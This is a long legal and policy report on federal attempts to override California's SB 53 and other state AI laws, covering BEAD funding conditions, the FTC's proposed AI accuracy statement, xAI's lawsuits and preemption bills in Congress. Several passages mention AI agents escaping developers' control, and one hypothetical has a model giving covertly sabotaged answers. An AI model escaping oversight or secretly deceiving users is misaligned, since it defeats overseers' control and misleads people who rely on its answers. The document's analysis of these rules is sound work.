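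### The broadband money California could lose

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program pays states to bring high-speed internet to places without it. In 2025 the Trump administration made changes to the program's rules that it said saved money. Under the December order, a state with an onerous AI law cannot receive "non-deployment funds", meaning BEAD money for activities other than building networks. This restriction applies only as far as federal law allows.

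The notice that would impose this condition was due on 11 March, but months later states were still waiting to learn how they could use the money. On 4 September the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that runs BEAD, said it would not issue more guidance on non-deployment funds right away. Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that the whole program had $21 billion left. NTIA planned to spend some of it connecting homes and businesses that the previous year's bidding had left out.

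At the end of September, a bipartisan group of senators led by Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and Republican Susan Collins pressed NTIA to release the guidance. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) called it "long-delayed". The delay affects every state that has money left, whether or not it regulates AI, so by then the AI condition had probably not denied California any money that other states had received.

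On 3 November, California accepted $1.4 billion in deployment money to build networks, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. The AI condition does not apply to that money. The federal government allocated about $1.86 billion to California in 2023, so at most about $460 million would be left for other purposes, and the amount could be lower if NTIA directs some of it to further construction. Even $460 million is small for a state that spends more than $300 billion a year, and it seems unlikely to persuade California to give up SB 53.

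California has already shown how it may respond to federal conditions it dislikes. The $1.4 billion in federal broadband money came with terms that forbid net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the state took the money and said it would stand behind its net neutrality laws anyway. Consumer advocates and telecommunications lawyers had urged the state to refuse because they feared the terms would effectively nullify those laws.

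The net neutrality terms apply to a state after it accepts the money, so California can accept first and dispute the terms later. It could not do the same with non-deployment funds, because the AI condition would make the state ineligible from the start, and California would have to sue to get any of that money.

It would have a reasonable case. The Supreme Court has said that conditions on federal grants should relate to the purpose of the spending, and a law about catastrophic risks from frontier models has little to do with laying internet cable. Trump seems to have anticipated this argument, because he told Commerce to explain in its notice how a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens BEAD construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. The point about applications is more plausible, but it would justify attaching AI conditions to almost any spending on the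 internet.

Agencies may attach conditions to their discretionary grants even if Commerce never publishes the list, so California could still face one. A state that agreed not to enforce its AI law would have to hold off only while it received the money. The order sets no total for the grants at risk. Congress sets the formulas that distribute most federal money for states, including Medicaid funding, so the order does not threaten that money.

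So far the threat of losing money has not stopped states from regulating. By June 2026, six months after the order, states were increasingly passing the kind of laws Trump had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California enacted its two audit laws in September.

### A federal disclosure standard from the FCC

The FCC regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting. Trump told its chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that "preempts conflicting State laws". If Commerce published its list on 11 March, the FCC had until 9 June to begin; otherwise, the FCC has no deadline.

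The FCC has apparently not adopted a standard. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the year's main attempts to override state AI laws mentioned nothing from the FCC.

Before Trump signed the order, the FCC had already raised state AI rules in a 2025 proceeding on barriers to building wired networks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups filed objections in that proceeding a week after the order, and a group of state attorneys general had filed comments the day before. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which it sent to the FTC the following July, describes the FCC proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy.

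An FCC standard could weaken SB 53 more than anything else in the order, since most of that Act's duties concern reporting and disclosure. The standard could be a binding regulation, unlike an executive order or a policy statement. Its effect would depend largely on which state laws the FCC treated as conflicting. A developer could publish a short safety report for the FCC and a longer one for California, so the FCC would have to bar states from requiring more than its standard does in order to displace California's stricter rule.

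The FCC's authority to write such a standard is doubtful. Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, and an AI developer is not a telephone company or a broadcaster. The FCC could argue that chatbots reach their users over networks it regulates, but so do banks and newspapers, and few people would say the FCC can set their disclosure rules.

### What the order exempts

Trump asked two of his advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, and the White House published a framework on 20 March 2026. He said the recommendation should not propose preempting state laws on child safety, on computing power and data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could add other topics to these exemptions.

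Frontier AI safety is not among the exemptions, but two of them could help California. The exemption for computing infrastructure might protect CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. The exemption for state purchasing would let California require independent tests of any model it buys. A developer could avoid those tests by not selling to the state, though it would lose a very large customer.

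The exemptions apply only to the recommendation for Congress and do not restrict the Justice Department or the agencies that award grants. If the task force thought a child safety law was burdensome and had a legal argument against it, it could challenge the law even though the White House would not ask Congress to preempt it.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC issued its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and Trump had asked the FTC to explain when it preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. The FTC's reasoning, as described in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), has five steps:

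1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give users what they ask for, faithfully and accurately.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect truthful answers, within the limits of the technology.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal misleads those customers, which can violate Section 5.
4. The company has no defence if it did so to comply with a state law.
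5. A state law that requires such conduct conflicts with Section 5, so federal law may preempt it by implication.

The first three steps resemble ordinary consumer protection. If a company sold a chatbot as an impartial shopping adviser but trained it to favour one brand of washing machine, customers could reasonably complain. The FTC distinguishes this steering from hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limitations. In its view, hallucinations alone do not violate Section 5, although a company may break the law by misleading customers about how often they occur.

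The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the proposal still applies deception law in a new way. The FTC usually objects to false claims about an AI product, but under the proposal it would also object to how a company designs and optimises a model.

This is harder to apply to state law. Suppose an employer asks an AI system to rank 100 job applicants by how much they are likely to sell. The developer worries that the rankings will favour men and that a state anti-discrimination law will make it liable, so it adjusts the system. The employer receives a ranking that also serves a goal it did not ask for. If the developer never mentions the adjustment, the FTC could say the developer deceived the employer.

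The developer can avoid this by telling the employer what it has done. The FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims can prevent liability, but it wants them to be prominent and lasting. A sentence buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts, may not be enough.

The FTC's main example is Colorado. The state's original AI Act imposed broad duties on companies to avoid outputs that could disadvantage protected groups. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, but the FTC says the new version raises similar concerns because it could make an AI company liable for discrimination by its customers. The FTC objects that this risk of liability might push a company to change its outputs, even if the law doesn't order it to.

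### The claim of implied preemption

The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. Its announcement instead says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Because this preemption extends only as far as the conflict, the FTC has to show a conflict for each duty a state imposes.

A direct conflict is hard to find because developers can disclose the changes they make. In the hiring example, a developer could adjust the rankings to satisfy state law and tell the employer about it to satisfy the FTC. Obeying both laws would be impossible only if the state required the adjustment and also forbade the developer to disclose it.

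The FTC would have to argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5. As Arnold & Porter described it, the argument might be that state liability could push developers into making changes that they find difficult to disclose fully, which would make undisclosed steering more common. That is possible, but it seems more like a reason to require better disclosure than to strike down the state law. The Supreme Court also had a binding federal regulation to compare with the state-law claim in the airbag case, whereas here it would have only a general ban on deception and an agency's opinion about how that ban applies.

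The FTC has some precedent for overriding state law. In the 1980s it adopted the Credit Practices Rule, which banned aggressive debt collection tactics that some states explicitly allowed. Creditors sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had written it to preempt state law only where the two directly conflicted. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, uses this case to explain why the FTC needs specific rules and cannot take over a whole area of law. Such a rule takes about seven years to make, so one begun in 2026 might not be ready until 2033, long after Trump leaves office. A policy statement is much quicker to produce but is not binding.

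TechFreedom, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that the text of Section 5 preempts no state law. It accepts that a state law on unfair or deceptive practices can still be preempted if it cannot coexist with the federal law, so it disagrees with the FTC mainly about how serious a conflict must be for preemption.

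The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and ask for comments, but did not adopt the policy. Congress designed the commission to have five members, so the two votes came from fewer than half of a full commission. The FTC's official notice of 7 July, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is labeled "Proposed policy statement; request for comments". The comment period ended on 31 July, and Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed four months later.

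The theory could reach a judge in two ways if the FTC adopts it. The FTC could bring a case against a company that changed its model to comply with a state law, or the Justice Department could use the theory in a lawsuit against a state.

### Objections to the FTC's proposal

In its comments of 31 July, EPIC argued that the FTC was trying to get around Congress, which had considered a ban on state AI laws and failed to pass one. This is a good political argument but legally incomplete, because a state law that conflicted with Section 5 would be preempted even without a new statute from Congress.

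EPIC's argument about deception is stronger. A practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. Reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, and they expect AI systems not to discriminate against them when they apply for a job or a flat. EPIC concluded that a company would be more likely to deceive its customers by ignoring state AI laws than by following them.

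However, a customer can expect a company to obey the law without knowing how this affects a particular answer. The employer in the hiring example might assume that the system was legal without realising that the developer had changed the rankings. This supports only a duty to tell the employer, not preemption of the state's anti-discrimination law.

EPIC also challenged the FTC's proposed statement by citing the agency's earlier case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC had accused Rite Aid of harming customers, especially Black, Asian, Latino and female customers, with a facial recognition system, and of failing to monitor or test the accuracy of the matches. The FTC treated biased output as a sign of inaccuracy in that case, but in the proposed statement it treats efforts to reduce bias as a possible cause of inaccuracy. Either can be true, depending on the system, so the FTC would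 need evidence about the particular model before it could call a change deceptive.

The law firm ZwillGen made a related criticism in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), arguing that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Developers train every commercial model to prefer some answers over others, such as polite or brief ones, or refusals of dangerous requests, so the FTC has no untouched output to compare with the final one.

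Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), objected on free speech grounds. They argued in joint comments (EFF, 2026) that the FTC would judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the vague wording would let officials put improper pressure on developers. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is targeting only misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is convincing for the chatbot that secretly favours one brand of washing machine, but less so when a model answers a disputed question about history and the FTC has to decide whether the answer is accurate or ideological.

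Companies still face a practical risk despite these objections. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could be deceiving consumers under the proposal even if its other goal is to comply with anti-discrimination laws or with state law in general. To avoid a federal investigation, a cautious company might therefore do only the minimum that a state requires. EPIC saw this as the purpose of the proposal.

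### Safety tests, refusals and shutdown orders

Most of California's November proposals fall outside the FTC's theory, which concerns a model's answers to users. Having an auditor test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not change those answers, and neither does requiring a company to report an escaped agent within 48 hours or disclose how much computing power it uses to automate AI development. The Rite Aid case suggests that Section 5 and state testing rules can both encourage companies to test their systems, since the FTC blamed Rite Aid for failing to test its own.

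State safety standards could come closer to a conflict. If California limited how much a model may help with making a pathogen, a developer could comply by training the model to refuse openly, so that the user would know it had withheld an answer. The developer could instead train the model to give instructions that looked right but contained a hidden error. The hidden error might be a better defence against a terrorist, who would not know to look elsewhere, but it would also mislead a vaccine researcher who asked a similar question. Inserting such errors would come very close to the conduct the FTC describes.

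California could prevent that conflict by requiring refusals to be visible. It could also require companies to tell users when they have been moved to a weaker model for safety reasons. The FTC might still object that a refusal is not what the user asked for, but AI companies have long published rules against helping people build weapons, so it would be hard to argue that a reasonable user expects such help.

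The FTC's argument about liability could also apply to more general state laws. If a state law is suspect because it gives developers a reason to change their models, then the Unfair Competition Law that Bonta is using against OpenAI could be suspect too, as could an ordinary negligence claim. The FTC has not gone that far, and a court would have good reason to reject a theory that threatened so much long-established state law. Developers could also disclose the changes they made in response to a lawsuit, as they could under Colorado's law.

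A shutdown order fits the theory even less, because a model that is switched off cannot give distorted answers. Customers would lose a service they had paid for, but they would not be deceived as long as the company told them why. The same is true if the state orders a company to stop a single agent or cut off one customer. To block a shutdown, the federal government would need a different argument, such as the burden on customers in the other 49 states, who would also lose the model.

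## The xAI lawsuits against Colorado and California

The fastest way to stop a state AI law is to persuade a judge to block it. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, has asked judges to block AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota, and the Justice Department backed it in Colorado and Minnesota. In all three cases, xAI relied on the Constitution's direct limits on the states, above all the First Amendment, rather than on federal preemption. Those limits apply whether or not Congress has passed a law on AI.

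### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, had little in common with California's SB 53. The Colorado law covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, education or health care. A bank that used AI to judge mortgage applications would have had duties under the law, and so would the company that built the system, regardless of the model's size.

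Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) quotes the definition, which covered any unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" made the Act much broader. If an employer's system rejected far more women than men, the developer could have had to show that it had taken reasonable care, even if nobody had designed the system to favour men.

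Developers also had to disclose how they tested for and reduced discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, they had 90 days to tell the state attorney general after discovering that a system had probably discriminated. Businesses that used the systems had to assess their impact every year and tell people when AI had helped make a decision about them. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

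Polis expressed "reservations" about the Act when he signed it, and Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic". Legislators could not agree on how to amend it, so they postponed its start to 30 June 2026. xAI's complaint drew on this criticism, quoting Polis and five other leading Colorado Democrats, according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*.

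### xAI's four claims against Colorado

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. The two sides put the case on hold before a judge had weighed any of the claims, so the state's likely answers have to come from existing law.

xAI's first claim was about free speech. The company argued that it would have to retrain Grok, add guardrails or rebalance its training data so that the model's answers matched Colorado's views on fairness. Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date* notes that xAI cited two recent Supreme Court decisions. In one, the Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. In the other, it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

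These precedents would help xAI if a state tried to control what Grok tells users about history or politics. They help less when an AI system influences a decision such as whether to approve a mortgage, which is the kind of use the Act covered. Discrimination law applies to a bank's refusal to lend even though the refusal is expressed in words, and Colorado could have argued that an AI system's score is part of the same lending transaction.

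xAI also invoked the dormant Commerce Clause. It has its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and no offices in Colorado, yet the Act would have applied if one of its systems affected a single Colorado resident. The company said this amounted to regulating business in other states. It added that the Act failed the Pike test, under which a court can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Retraining a model for the whole country to satisfy one state would be a heavy burden.

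Colorado had a good answer to the first half of this argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers who had to change their barns were in other states. The Court refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it affects how businesses operate elsewhere. The Pike claim would have depended on evidence, including whether xAI needed to retrain Grok for everyone. It would not have needed to if it could have adjusted Grok only for customers who used it in hiring or lending, or declined to sell it for those purposes in Colorado.

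xAI's third claim was that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care" were too vague to tell a company what to do. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and courts have applied it to new technologies for well over a century. But a developer in early 2026 had few examples of what a careful AI company does about bias. Weiser was still writing rules that could have explained it.

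xAI's last claim challenged the Act's exemption from its definition of discrimination for using AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that this let companies treat people differently by race and sex without the strong justification the Constitution requires. The claim had some merit, because the Supreme Court has become much more hostile to race-conscious programmes. Colorado could have replied that advertising a job more widely takes nothing from anyone. Even if the state had lost on this point, a judge might have struck out only the exemption.

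### The Justice Department's intervention

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed. It was the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's own complaint rested only on the Equal Protection Clause and left out xAI's arguments about speech, commerce and vagueness.

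The department's main argument was that Colorado would force companies to discriminate. For example, an AI system might choose eight men and two women for 10 jobs. If the developer fears that the state will treat this gap as evidence of discrimination, it has a reason to adjust the rankings until the gap shrinks. Each woman added to the list would replace a man. The department argued that this would be intentional sex discrimination and that the state could not lawfully require it.

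The argument is strongest if the only way to close a gap between groups is to favour one of them, but there is often another way. A hiring system might mark applicants down for time out of work, which is more common among mothers, even though it does not predict how well someone will do the job. A developer that dropped this factor would help women without looking at any applicant's sex. The Act also required reasonable care rather than equal results.

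The theory could reach much further than Colorado. Federal employment law has long restricted hiring practices that have unjustified unequal effects, even where the employer meant no harm. Barnes & Thornburg warned that a win for the department might limit what both federal agencies and states can require. The department's second argument attacked only the diversity exemption that xAI had also challenged.

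The department did not claim that federal law preempted the Act. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states. Its press statement focused on ideology and did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force. According to Proskauer (2026), the department said Colorado was requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

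The Justice Department also had a procedural reason to choose equal protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join an existing equal protection lawsuit over race, sex, religion or similar characteristics if he certifies that the case is of general public importance. The acting attorney general certified this one, which gave the department legal grounds to act that Trump's executive order could not provide. The same route would not work against SB 53, because developers' duties to publish a safety framework and report an escaped agent do not depend on anyone's race or sex.

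### The pause in enforcement and the replacement law

Weiser then agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI while the court considered a request to block it. In return, xAI agreed not to make that request until he had finished his rules. xAI, Weiser and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines and cancel a hearing, because legislators might replace the Act before it took effect.

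Four days after the joint request, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered a pause in enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, the order protected companies from penalties and investigation for any violation that took place up to the 14th day after a ruling on the injunction.

On 14 May, Polis signed a narrower law to replace the Act, 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department moved to join the case. No court had ruled on the constitutional claims by then, and the original duties never took effect. Federal opposition continued, and the Federal Trade Commission criticised the new law in July.

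Colorado might have replaced the Act without the lawsuit. Its leaders had wanted to change the Act for two years, and the 30 June start date was already putting pressure on them. xAI and the Justice Department probably made it harder for them to do nothing or postpone the date again, because either choice would have left the state defending an Act that its own attorney general had criticised.

The pause in enforcement is better evidence of what a lawsuit can do by itself. xAI obtained it without proving any of its claims, mainly because Weiser had little desire to enforce the Act. An attorney general who believed in the law would have had less reason to agree to a pause.

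### California's training data law

Bonta took a different approach when xAI sued over AB 2013, a law about the text, images and other material that developers use to train AI. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and since 1 January 2026 developers have had to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data if they offer a generative AI system to people in California. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), AB 2013 has no minimum company size, so it covers a small start-up's free image generator even though SB 53 would not apply.

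The summary must cover 12 topics. The developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, give their approximate size and explain how they serve the system's purpose. It must also say whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether it bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by an AI system or other program. AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft, or national defence under federal control.

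Legislators did not specify how detailed a developer's summary of its training data must be. A developer might write only that it used "publicly available internet data", or it might list 200 websites. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted fairly general disclosures, with OpenAI's the more general of the two. xAI can hardly say that compliance would ruin it if California accepts those disclosures, but its objections become stronger if the state demands much more detail.

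AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, the same general statute that Bonta is using against OpenAI.

Supporters of AB 2013 see it as a safety measure as well as a consumer law. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best protection against models that help people build biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders cannot check whether developers have done so without disclosure. A general summary would help outsiders only a little, because a developer could truthfully say that it had filtered its data for safety without revealing whether the filter caught the most dangerous research papers.

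### Why the district court refused to block AB 2013

xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a short disclosure that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. California argued that xAI had no standing to sue, meaning no real injury for the court to remedy. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, because xAI had disclosed only part of what AB 2013 might require and the state would not promise to leave it alone.

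That was xAI's only success. On 4 March 2026 Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which required the company to show that it was likely to win. He considered three claims.

xAI argued that the state was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property, and training data could well include some. If xAI had bought an unusual archive of medical conversations, for example, a rival that learned of the purchase might buy the same archive. Bernal recognised that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general and had not claimed that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

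xAI may be able to fix this. Companies in trade secret cases often describe their secrets in sealed documents that the public cannot read, and xAI can offer better evidence later in the case. Sokhansanj also thought that AB 2013's retroactive reach could help the company, because a developer that collected data in 2022 had less reason to expect that it would have to describe them. A company that begins collecting data now has had plenty of warning.

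The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The government generally needs a good reason to make someone speak, and how strong that reason must be depends on the kind of speech. xAI wanted the judge to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California said the summaries were commercial speech, which gets less protection.

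Bernal mostly sided with the state. He found that AB 2013 helps people choose between AI products, so it probably regulates commercial speech. California therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI said that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data, which Bernal found hard to believe. A hospital choosing a chatbot might well want to know whether the developer had trained it on patients' personal information.

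The judge was less sure whether AB 2013 required more than necessary, because neither side had yet produced enough evidence. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech. That was not enough for an injunction in March, but California could still lose at trial.

xAI's complaint of vagueness did not get far. It objected that legislators had not defined words such as "dataset", but Bernal pointed out that xAI used that word throughout its own complaint. He left some narrower questions for later, including whether AB 2013 covers a system that a developer has licensed from someone else.

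### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the law asks only for factual, high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In its September reply, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

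The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, supported California in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. It also wrote that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's own speech unduly.

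The judges heard the case on 18 November, the day Newsom released his recommendations. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question was fair because the 12 topics in AB 2013 are a minimum, and the state could in theory ask for more. California could answer it with official guidance on how much detail is enough, which would also weaken xAI's claims about vagueness and trade secrets.

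Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only a temporary injunction, so xAI could lose it and still win the case.

Another Ninth Circuit decision may hint at how the court would treat California's AI disclosure laws. On 9 November it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Most of AB 2013 resembles the rule the court allowed, because it requires facts about a company's own work, such as the sources of its datasets. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk are closer to the reports on financial risk,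 because both involve predictions.

SB 53 could therefore be the more vulnerable law on free speech grounds. Sokhansanj warned that if courts accepted xAI's broadest arguments about compelled speech, they would cast doubt on SB 53 and many ordinary disclosure laws. SB 53 is safer on trade secrets because it lets developers redact them.

### The Minnesota case

xAI had more success against Minnesota, which passed a ban on AI "nudification" in May 2026. The law forbids companies to let users create realistic images of a real person's intimate body parts when the original photo does not show them. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

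xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. Its complaint rests on the First Amendment alone, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a litigation tracker. The company says the ban covers too much lawful speech. In August the Justice Department filed in support of it, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

District Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the ban. He thought that xAI would have sued much sooner if it had feared serious harm, and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota, stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order does not mean that the law is unconstitutional.

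The Minnesota ban is easier than SB 53 to attack as a restriction on speech, because it controls which images people can make. The case still matters to California because it shows that a state law can pass almost unanimously, survive two challenges before a trial judge and then lose its force on appeal within weeks.

The Justice Department has so far challenged state AI laws in court mainly by supporting xAI. It joined a lawsuit the company had started in Colorado and backed one in Minnesota. It apparently won no final judgment against a state AI law in the task force's first year. Trump had wanted the task force to challenge state laws on interstate commerce and preemption grounds, but the department used neither argument in its Colorado complaint.

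### Where courts have considered preemption

At least one federal court has accepted a preemption argument against a state AI law. In August 2025 a judge in California held that federal law preempted AB 2655, a 2024 state law that required large online platforms to block or label deceptive AI-made content about elections. The judge relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 explicitly bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it, so this was express preemption by an existing statute and did not depend on Trump's AI policy.

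Musk's social media company X made the same argument against a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, but Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that Section 230 did not override that law. She let X continue with its free speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The results may differ partly because California had told platforms how to handle their users' posts, whereas Minnesota made it a crime for a person to share certain deepfakes close to an election.

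Section 230 would be a poor basis for challenging SB 53. When OpenAI reports that it lost control of an agent, or publishes its plan for testing a model, it is describing its own conduct rather than being held liable for something a user posted. A developer that wanted to argue that federal law preempts SB 53 would need a different statute, and Congress has not passed one on frontier AI safety.

### The absence of a federal suit against SB 53

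Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in federal court by early December 2026, although it has been in force for 11 months and the Justice Department's task force has existed for almost as long. This does not prove that the law is constitutional, since a company may prefer to wait until the state tries to punish it, or until the Ninth Circuit decides how far California can go in demanding information.

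The largest developers also have little reason to sue. Several had promised to publish safety frameworks before SB 53 required it, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. A lawsuit would invite customers and legislators to ask what the company wanted to hide. The department could sue without them, but it would have to make its own case about speech, commerce or preemption, and it could not rely on a civil rights claim.

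The November recommendations could lead companies that have put up with SB 53 to sue. Writing a safety framework costs a large developer little, but a cap on recursive self-improvement could cost it a great deal, and a shutdown order could take its main product off the market. California would probably defend a new law as firmly as it has defended AB 2013, since Governor-elect Becerra has promised to build on the recommendations. A challenger would therefore be unlikely to get an early agreement like the one xAI reached in Colorado.

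## Bills in Congress to preempt state AI laws

Only Congress can replace state AI laws with one national policy, which was the aim of Trump's December 2025 executive order. Members have tried repeatedly since May 2025, but no bill has become law. The proposed bans on state laws have become narrower since then, and the federal duties offered in exchange have grown. The 2025 version would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace those laws. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would bar states from regulating three subjects, with no end date, and let federal officials suspend a dangerous model.

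### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package that included a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted a few kinds of laws, mainly those that made AI easier to deploy or treated it like any other technology.

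Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But everything in a budget bill has to concern spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. A state could still regulate AI, but it would lose the funds. Trump's executive order later used the same idea. A last-minute compromise shortened the ban to five years and exempted more laws, including some that protect children. It collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had helped negotiate it, withdrew her support.

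The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Fewer senators oppose preemption than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail, and within a year Blackburn had drafted a preemption bill of her own. The vote did show that a ban without federal protections could not pass the Senate.

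### The defence bill and the White House framework

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 through the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. The bill does not have to follow the budget rules, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate, and preemption did not have them. The leaders gave up in early December, days before Trump signed his executive order.

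On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a guide for software buyers, describes it as four pages of policy direction with no enforcement mechanism. Congress would still have to decide which companies to cover, which agency to put in charge, what penalties to set and, most importantly, what wording would preempt state law.

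Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, was much longer. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* treats it as one of the two major federal developments of that month. She presented it as a way to turn the December order into law and create "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Unlike the moratorium, her draft would have imposed a federal duty of care on AI developers and required some online platforms to protect minors.

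She also proposed phasing out Section 230, the liability shield for websites. That would have brought every large social media company into a fight over AI, which probably made the draft harder to pass. House Democrats responded with a bill against preemption, called GUARDRAILS.

### The Great American AI Act

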